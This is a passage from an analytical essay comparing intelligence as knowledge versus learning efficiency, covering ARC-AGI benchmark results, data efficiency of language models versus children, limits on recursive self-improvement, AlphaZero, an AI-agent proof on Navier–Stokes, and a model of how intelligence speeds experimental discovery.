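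This result separates learning efficiency from knowledge of facts, but not from knowledge in general. A method for tracking brackets is also information that a model stores in its weights, and Chollet's formula would count it as a prior on any task where it helped. A definition of intelligence as knowledge therefore has to specify whether methods of learning count as knowledge, and a definition based on learning efficiency has to specify which of those methods a system may start with.

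Experimenters can still change either knowledge or efficiency while holding the other roughly constant. An engineer can delete an endgame table without changing the learning program, and a researcher can change the weight decay while training a model on the same text. Outside such experiments, knowledge and efficiency usually change together. A system that learns efficiently soon acquires more knowledge, which makes further learning easier or, after too much of the wrong training, harder.

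## What tests of current AI systems show

Examiners can rarely delete part of a finished AI system's knowledge or retrain it on different text, so they can't easily tell how much of a single score reflects what the system knows and how much reflects how well it learns. A model might improve on a medical exam because it knows more medicine, because it reasons better from what it knows, or because its developers trained it on similar questions.

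In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose using different words for these cases. They define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They call success that comes from training on the same kind of task "achievement", and argue that many AI benchmark results show this. Similarly, a student who works through a hundred practice papers will usually do better on an aptitude test, but few teachers would conclude that the student's aptitude has risen.

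The proposal is sensible but hard to apply to language models. It requires knowing what a system was trained on, and AI companies publish little about that. Novelty is also a matter of degree, and few tasks are entirely new to a model trained on much of the public internet. Some test designers have therefore tried to invent tasks that are new to everyone.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, together with the definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words and require only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines more steps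 in each rule. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first set and about 300 seconds in the second.

These controls limit only the knowledge a puzzle requires, so a test-taker can still bring more. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version of the test, describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, uses a program to pick out the correct solutions, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practiced something close to almost any puzzle on the test, even if it has never seen the test.

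The paper argues that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colors. But its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's color code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

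### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of controls. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things out. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

They also used a practical version of algorithmic complexity to check that the games differed. They looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half the combined length of their separate solutions, which would suggest that the games were too similar. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately have little overlap with the public ones.

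The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is the median number among the human testers who finished the level. If people needed 10 actions, a system that needed 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needed 100 scores 1 percent. A system earns a small, capped bonus for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so a system that fails the last of five levels can't score above 67 percent on that game.

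The number of actions roughly measures the experience term in Chollet's formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, treats action efficiency as learning efficiency and says the new score should allow the first formal comparison between people and AI. But the score leaves out priors, which Chollet's formula counts against a system. It also leaves out computation, since only moves that affect the game count as actions. A system could search through thousands of imagined moves before making a real one without losing points. A high score therefore shows that a system needed little experience with a new game, but not that it started with little relevant knowledge or used little computation.

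The human baseline is also easy to misunderstand, because a system that scores 100 percent does considerably better than a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and in one game 12 of 14 players failed. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median soon after the launch, but this raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

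### Scores from May 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's verified results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

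| Date | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026) puts it at 81.2 percent in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results ARC Prize released in December.

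In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer as fair, but not software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

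Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, which is another case where the result depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same help.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after the systems could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

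People are still much cheaper than Astra. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost $4,100 in total. ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. Astra was ahead of people by September if efficiency means needing little experience, but people were still far ahead if it means using few resources, as in Yudkowsky's definition.

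### Better learning or practice on similar games

The main evidence that the models have become better learners is their success on games that nobody outside ARC Prize and its testing partners should have seen. Help designed for particular games doesn't carry over reliably to others. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build software aids around three public games and then tried the aids on the rest. One aid raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. A system that solves every private game with only general-purpose settings must be able to handle a wide range of rules.

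Astra's notes also look like the product of learning. For each game, it developed a shorthand that recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Earlier models had often relied on what they already knew. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 percent. The two models sometimes mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one such as Breakout, so their existing knowledge made them worse at learning the new rules.

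A developer can train a model on thousands of games similar to the private ones without using the private games themselves. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports ARC Prize's view that Opus 5 owed its lead to better reasoning, but also describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

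The annual contests show how much specialized preparation can raise scores. In 2025, a small model trained on artificial puzzles won with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent with a system that runs offline. These systems can learn a new rule from a few examples, but their builders designed them for this kind of puzzle. Gignac and Szodorai would probably credit them with a good deal of achievement.

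Both explanations can be true at once. Practice on many varied games could teach a model general ways to explore, much as Jiang and colleagues' models learned general methods from sorted lists and brackets. If so, the model should also improve on games that look quite different, but Opus 5 improved on those only to a limited extent. Witness is one test of one model, so it provides little evidence about Astra. Astra can still improve its score in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, but not in the adapted one, where its score is already perfect.

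Even a perfect score does not establish what a system has learned. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that people and models can need similar numbers of actions without forming the same concepts or revising the same hypotheses. Such differences matter for predicting how a model will perform when the rules change, but not for the narrower claim that it needs few actions.

The paper on ARC-AGI-3 claims that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and where something can check their answers exactly, whereas domain knowledge doesn't limit human reasoning. The claim about models describes those of early 2026 fairly well, but the claim about humans is too strong. A person who knows no law will struggle to reason about a legal case, and Ackerman's work on adult experts also suggests that people depend heavily on what they know.

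A few systems start with almost no knowledge, which makes their scores easier to interpret. ARC Prize lists CompressARC, a program with no pretraining and no outside data, which scores between 20 and 34 percent on the first set of puzzles and 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. o3, which was trained on a large share of the internet, did about as well on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. However, the program relies on pattern detectors that they built in to supply core knowledge.

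Astra solves far more puzzles than either program, but it starts with far more information. Chollet's formula could therefore rank CompressARC above Astra or far below it, depending on how much of Astra's training counts as relevant.

### How much text people and machines need

ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's experience from the start of a new game, while studies of data efficiency count it from the start of training. By the second measure, people are far more efficient. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 100,000 times as many.

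This ratio exaggerates how inefficient models are, because Llama 3 has learned things a 12-year-old hasn't, such as organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. A fairer comparison would measure how much text each needs to learn the same skill. BabyLM approximates this by limiting entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text and testing their models on grammar and language understanding.

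On those tests, the best models in the first contest outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, as Warstadt and colleagues reported in the contest's 2023 findings. So for basic language skills, most of the 100,000-fold gap seems to come from how developers usually train models. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from easy to hard, but this mostly didn't help.

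The findings from the 2024 contest report a strong positive relationship between the computation a team used for training and its average score. Teams could train on the same text hundreds of times, which a child can't do, until the organizers limited them to ten passes in 2025. Under Chollet's definition, repeated text still counts as experience until the system absorbs it, so a model that needs 100 passes over 100 million words may be no more efficient than one that reads 10 billion different words once.

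Developers have a practical reason to study training on repeated text, since computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do if it were trained on only 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. Making the model bigger and repeating the text eventually made it worse at predicting new text. They fixed this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions.

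The full method could match the standard one with an estimated 5.17 times less data. Most of the benefit doesn't require running many models, because a single model one-eighth the size of the combined group could learn from the group's predictions and keep 83 percent of the gain from combining models. Similar methods gave a 17.5-fold saving in data when used to continue training an existing model on mathematical text.

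Changing what a model has to predict can also help it learn more from the same text. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass over the same text is a different exercise. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about four passes with ordinary models and about 100 with diffusion models. The diffusion models needed much more computation to benefit.

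These gains in learning efficiency are real but small next to the raw gap between models and people. Jiang and colleagues' training on artificial sequences reduced the need for English text by a factor of about 1.8. Nobody has shown that this gain and Kim, Kotha and colleagues' factor of 5.17 would multiply, but if they did, models would need about a ninth as much text, and a 100,000-fold raw gap would still be more than 10,000-fold. Most of these experiments used small models and little text by commercial standards, so the savings could be larger or smaller at the scale of Astra.

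### Whether evolution counts as human training data

Some researchers think comparing AI systems with children is unfair because children inherit the results of evolution. The genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained network, but researchers can estimate how much it could change the comparison.

Zheng and Meister's generous upper limit for the information in the genome is $6 \times 10^9$ bits. At one bit per character and about six characters per word, including the space, that equals a billion words of well-compressed English. Adding this to a child's 100 million words reduces the 100,000-fold gap to about 10,000. With Mahoney's figure of $10^7$ bits, the genome is equivalent to fewer than 2 million words, and the gap hardly changes.

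This calculation treats all bits as equally useful, which is its main weakness. A few thousand bits that specify a good learning rule could save a child more experience than a billion bits of facts. Evolution may therefore explain much of why children learn so efficiently, even though it passed on little information. If so, children are still efficient learners.

Another approach is to count everything that happened in evolution, including the lives and deaths of countless animals. That total is vastly larger than any training set. But it measures what it took to produce the human learner, and the matching figure for a machine would include the research that produced its design and the evolution of the researchers. The total is useful for comparing two ways of creating minds, but not for measuring how much a child or a finished training program can learn from a given text.

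Children also take in information other than words. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in, mostly through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had received as text. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the data would compress to a much smaller amount. And children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

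### A test that scores both quantities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores both knowledge and learning. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence.

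GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 of 100 points, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Of those points, GPT-4 earned 8 out of a possible 10 for general knowledge, and GPT-5 earned 9. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to fluid intelligence, rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and still have it in later sessions.

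Because all ten abilities count equally, a system that could never remember anything new could still score 90, so a high total can hide a serious weakness. Equal weights are simple but hard to justify, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. They also argue that developers use very long prompts and search tools to make up for missing memory. If the evaluator treats the search tool and its files as part of the system, some of the memory weakness disappears.

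The zero for memory is compatible with the later results on ARC-AGI-3. Astra learns a game's rules while it plays and keeps its notes until the game ends. Unless someone saves those notes or trains the model on them, it starts the next game with the same weights and no record of the last one. A person who played all 55 games would probably improve along the way. ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for improvement between games, so a system can get a perfect score without lasting memory.

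### Open-ended work

The tests so far have goals that a program or an answer key can check, but real work often doesn't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

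In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A lack of facts is probably not the main problem, since the models were trained on far more text than any Epoch employee has read.

The study doesn't show that poor learning was the problem either. The tasks come from one organization, and some of what its employees know, such as what a finished report should look like, may never have appeared in any training data. A talented new employee might also fall short in the first week, but would remember the corrections and probably do better by the third month. The models' weakness at storing new memories could therefore matter more in a job than in a short test.

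ARC Prize rejects definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work, since developers can buy skill at particular jobs. That is a good reason not to treat success at work as proof of efficient learning. But Epoch's results show that efficient learning doesn't guarantee success at work either. A model can learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people and still produce research that its users wouldn't accept from a colleague.

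### Where the measures agree and where they part

Scores on the different measures mostly rise together from one generation of models to the next. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on both knowledge and reasoning, and the models that later did best on ARC-AGI-3 also did much better than o3 on ARC-AGI-2. Someone who only wants to know whether AI systems have improved since 2023 will reach the same conclusion with almost any test.

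The measures give more conflicting results for models from the same month. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable leads by about 9 points on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, though Astra's perfect score in the adapted setup would suggest a very different comparison. Fable also leads by 17 points on Epoch's tests of real work, where Astra averaged 65 percent. Users report a similar split. Mowshowitz describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted.

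Measures of learning efficiency differ most depending on whether they count experience during a task or during training. Astra needs about half as many moves as a person to learn a new game, but models like it need vastly more text than a person to reach the point where they can do this. Both comparisons correctly measure learning efficiency, but from different starting points, the first after training and the second before it.

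None of these tests directly measures how well a system comes up with ideas that nobody has had before. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require systems to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

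## Where new knowledge comes from

An AI system that has read everything people have written can still add to its knowledge by working out more from the information it already has or by making new observations. The difference matters for forecasts because developers can speed up computing by buying more chips, but a crop trial still takes a growing season. How fast machines can gain knowledge therefore depends partly on how much of it they can calculate without new observations.

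### A program that gets no outside information

In June 2008 Mahoney asked the members of a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent, with no outside advice and no outside judge to pick the better versions. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes Mahoney's later attempt to define the term. Mahoney counted books on how to write books as an example, but not machine learning, human education or evolution, because self-improvement in this sense adds no outside information to what was there at the start.

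Mahoney also wrote a simple self-improving program and drafted a paper about it. The computer scientist Yampolskiy reports the draft's definitions and main result in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Mahoney defines a goal as a function that scores every output. A program is self-improving if, given a special input, it outputs a second program that is better at reaching the goal, which outputs a third that is better still, and so on forever.

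Each program in this sequence completely determines the next one. Anyone who has the first program, $P_1$, can therefore produce all the others by repeating one step, which is to run the current program on the special input and replace it with its output. To produce the $n$th program, a computer needs only $P_1$, the number $n$, and an instruction to repeat that step $n-1$ times. This puts an upper limit on the $n$th program's algorithmic complexity:

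$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{overhead}$$

Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 bits for a million and 30 for a billion. The overhead covers the repeat instruction and a few bits that mark where the number ends. So after a million rounds of self-improvement, the latest program is more complex than the first by only about 20 bits plus the overhead.

Mahoney took this as a limit on how much knowledge self-improvement can produce. The conclusion is natural if knowledge means information and algorithmic complexity is the right way to measure it. By this count, a million generations of self-improving programs would gain about 20 bits, which a person learns in ten seconds at the two bits per second that Landauer measured.

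Even those 20 bits may be useless. In the discussion of Mahoney's question, Peter de Blanc described a machine that builds an exact copy of itself, except that it adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Only finitely many machines have a complexity at or below any given level, so some descendant must be more complex than the original. This disproved Mahoney's earlier, stronger claim that no machine can output one more complex than itself. But the extra complexity comes entirely from the model number, and a higher model number doesn't make a machine more capable.

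### Why self-improvement may not need more bits

Real AI systems take in data, so the limit doesn't apply to them in this form. Thomas McCabe made this point in the same discussion, noting that the input to any real device is enormously complex. Accounting for data adds a term for its complexity to the right-hand side of the inequality. A system that reads a billion bits of incompressible text can gain up to a billion bits. Mahoney's definition excludes systems that take in data, which keeps the theorem true but means it covers no current language model.

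Higher complexity also doesn't make a program better at anything. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a mind could raise its complexity to any level by storing random bits, but it would learn no mathematics from them. A better program can easily be simpler. A program that multiplies correctly is less complex than one that has memorized a long list of wrong answers to multiplication problems.

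Yudkowsky also imagines a computer that simulates $10^{44}$ organisms, makes them compete, and prints out the winner. That number is one estimate of how many organisms have ever lived on Earth. The winner is no more complex than the program that specified the tournament, however intricate it looks. In a more extreme example, a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilization across many galaxies. Everything that civilization learns adds up to 400 bits. A single human being is far more complex, because it takes many more bits to pick out one particular brain from all the possible ones, but the civilization would be better at solving a hard mathematical problem.

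Nobody could run that program for long enough, and algorithmic complexity ignores running time. The blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers an online version of the complexity argument. One of its readers reduces the argument to the claim that a machine can build only what it could already simulate, so it has no reason to build anything. The reader answers that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. If a program replaces itself with an equivalent that does a year's work in a day, it has gained no complexity, but most people would call that an improvement. In Sunehag's terms, a short program can have an output that takes an enormous amount of work to produce.

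*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a version of information theory for observers with limited computing time. In the standard theory, processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source, but for an observer with limited time, computation can create information. The paper's simplest example is a cryptographic generator that turns a short secret number into a long string of digits. If a 256-bit secret produces a billion-bit string, the string's algorithmic complexity is little more than 256 bits, but an observer who doesn't know the secret has no practical way to compress the string and has to treat it as a billion bits of information. Those digits are useless, but computation can also make useful information available, such as the chess endgame tables described earlier.

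### Self-play

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, gained a great deal of knowledge by computing alone. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it became stronger than the other programs in all three. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while its main rival, the conventional engine Stockfish, examined 70 million. AlphaZero had evidently learned from training which positions were worth examining.

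Mahoney's limit applies to AlphaZero, but it didn't stop AlphaZero from improving. If the program gets its random choices from a generator with a fixed starting number, anyone with the original code, that number and the number of training games can reproduce the trained network exactly. Specifying a million games takes 20 bits, so the trained network is hardly more complex than the untrained one, even though training took it from random play to playing better than any human. AlphaZero therefore gained almost no knowledge if knowledge is algorithmic complexity, but a great deal if knowledge is task-relevant information that a system has ready to use.

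Mahoney had considered something very similar in 2008. An agent would make a randomly modified copy of itself, the two would play chess, and the loser would die. Mahoney expected this to produce very good chess players but doubted that it could go on forever, since the agents might eventually solve chess and have nothing left to improve. That is correct in principle, but chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions, and AlphaZero surpassed the best human players without coming close to solving the game. A forecaster needs to know how far above human ability the limit lies, not just that it exists.

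Mahoney also argued that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent must already be that intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a brilliant physicist. The claim about testing also fails for chess, because a beginner who knows the rules can find out which of two grandmasters is better by having them play a long match and counting the wins.

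Many other tasks lack such a simple test. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes self-play from a loop in which a language model writes its own training text and a related model judges it. AlphaZero generates its own games, but the rules of chess determine who won. In the language-model loop, if both models make the same mistake, nothing independent corrects it. The paper adds that broad self-improvement is especially difficult because the judge may need to improve as well.

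*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) offers a proof that the gain from each round of a closed training loop never rises, and that outside data can raise it again. The proof assumes that each round changes the model no more than the round before, and the conclusion follows almost directly. The paper argues that this assumption holds because the model trains only on its own outputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports similar results, including that models get worse when they train on their own output without an external signal. It also notes that none of these results limits what AI systems can achieve when people direct the process, which is roughly how leading AI companies work now.

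### The Navier–Stokes proof

In mathematics, as in chess, a program can check the result. The clearest example of new mathematical knowledge from computing is the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to determine whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

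OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result to build on. One group of about 10,000 agents succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

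The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which is as much language as 650 people take in while growing up, using the earlier estimate of 200 million tokens per childhood. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

In terms of algorithmic complexity, the agents discovered very little. A short program could list every possible text in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof that settles the question, and stop at the first success. The proof it found would be no more complex than the axioms, the checking program and the problem statement combined. But a 30-symbol alphabet allows about $10^{1477}$ texts of 1,000 characters, so no computer could finish the search. The agents' achievement was to find a proof with an amount of computing that a company could afford.

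The agents didn't have to observe any fluids, but they did have outside information. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, including decades of published mathematics. OpenAI's staff collected useful ideas from the different groups and passed them on. OpenAI decided to try the problem because it had heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the rival mathematicians' work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the rivals' use of its products had helped to improve its models.

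The proof is therefore good evidence that computing can add something important to a large body of inherited knowledge, but not that a machine could have started from nothing. AlphaZero came much closer to starting from nothing, though only in games whose rules fit on a page.

Mahoney also doubted how much tests of this kind show. People know that a problem is hard only because many others have failed to solve it, so solving it shows only that an agent is slightly more intelligent than those who failed. For Navier–Stokes, those who failed include most of the mathematicians who worked on the problem over 90 years. An agent even slightly better than all of them at such problems would greatly affect the pace of research.

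### Luuk's model of experiments

Some knowledge doesn't follow from anything a system already has. An AI doctor can't deduce whether a new patient is allergic to penicillin unless someone tests the patient or the records contain a clue. Yudkowsky accepts that such knowledge differs from what people can work out by reasoning alone. In his example, looking at the stars helps people find out where in the universe they are, but probably won't teach them mathematics they couldn't have worked out with their eyes closed.

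Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery that depends on experiments. Luuk compares systems with access to the same knowledge and the same amount of computing. Each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, and the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass an agreed test more often, with those at the top of the list counting most. Because the systems have access to the same knowledge, any difference in score comes from how well they use it.

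Luuk illustrates the importance of prior knowledge with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but had no chance of discovering relativity. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. The example is persuasive, but it mixes knowledge that needs observation with knowledge that doesn't. People invented algebra and calculus mostly by thinking, so a much faster thinker might have invented them in one lifetime, but would still have needed the measurements of light. Luuk also mentions that Archimedes couldn't have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires no observation.

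In the mathematical model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, a fraction $r$ of which are productive. Intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$, the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that a test leads to a discovery is therefore

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Every test takes the same time, whoever chooses it. The speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two researchers' chances:

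$$M = \frac{\beta_{high} + (1-\beta_{high})\,r}{\beta_{low} + (1-\beta_{low})\,r}$$

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. A researcher with an intelligence of 0.9 succeeds in $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$ of tests, about 4.8 times as often as one with an intelligence of 0.1, who succeeds in $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If each test takes a month and a project needs ten discoveries in a row, the more intelligent researcher finishes in about 11 months and the other in about 53, while even a perfect researcher would need 10.

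The speed-up is larger when productive hypotheses are rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9.

| Productive hypotheses | Tests per discovery at 0.9 | Tests per discovery at 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Luuk also ran computer simulations in which each discovery could open up new hypotheses, much as one technology makes another possible. The six scenarios differed in the time per test, the share of useless hypotheses, the amount of starting knowledge and other factors. For the same two levels of intelligence, the speed-up ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

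Two of these scenarios differed only in how many hypotheses were guaranteed to be useless. The speed-up was 1.8 when none were and 7.5 when three-quarters were. It grew because the less intelligent agent became slower, while the more intelligent agent's time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13. Luuk concludes that forecasts of a fast takeoff need both a large advantage over people and a short total time, and that a large advantage doesn't guarantee a short time.

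Luuk set each test to take 100 units of time in a simulated physical domain and one unit in a digital domain. Even a perfect agent then needed 902 units to make all the available discoveries in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Both totals amount to about nine tests, so most of the gap comes from the assumed test lengths.

### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling of 9 comes from how Luuk defined the scale, not from a fact about intelligence. Since $\beta$ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so nobody can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher whose $\beta$ is 0.1. If ordinary scientists are at 0.01, the ceiling is 100. When Luuk set the weaker agent's intelligence to 0.0009 and kept the other at 0.9, the ceiling became 1,000 and the largest simulated speed-up was 82. We can't tell from the model where human scientists are on this scale.

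Intelligence also affects only which hypothesis the researcher tests, not the test's design or how much the researcher can learn from it. Real scientists can do far better by choosing a more informative experiment.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples and knows that exactly one contains a certain virus. A technician who tests the samples one at a time in random order will need about 512 tests on average. A second technician mixes a little blood from half the samples, tests the mixture to learn which half contains the virus, and repeats this with the infected half until one sample is left, which takes ten tests. The second technician is about 50 times as fast but no better at guessing which sample is infected. At the start, testing one sample yields about 0.01 bits of information, while testing half the samples together yields one bit. Luuk's model does not account for skill in choosing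 tests, although it is a form of intelligence that good experimenters obviously have.

The laboratory could also test all the samples at once if it had enough equipment. That takes money more than intelligence, but the total time would no longer depend on the number of tests. Luuk acknowledges several other limitations, including that the model leaves out the reuse of earlier results and any knowledge that comes from reasoning alone.

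Luuk disputes the view that reasoning could replace most experiments, pointing out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. This shows how long confirmation can take. Still, physicists knew from the prediction what kind of particle to look for, so they didn't have to test thousands of unrelated ideas first.

The model's general point still holds despite these objections. If a project requires slow tests that can't be run at the same time, greater intelligence can't finish it sooner than those tests allow. A drug trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. But a more intelligent researcher may find a measurement that can be taken after a month and predicts five-year survival, so the number and length of the necessary tests depend partly on intelligence.

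### Data and local knowledge

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a conclusion similar to Luuk's through a different argument. Benthall treats an intelligent system as a predictor that assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Such a system can improve in four ways: by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better probabilities, or getting better data.

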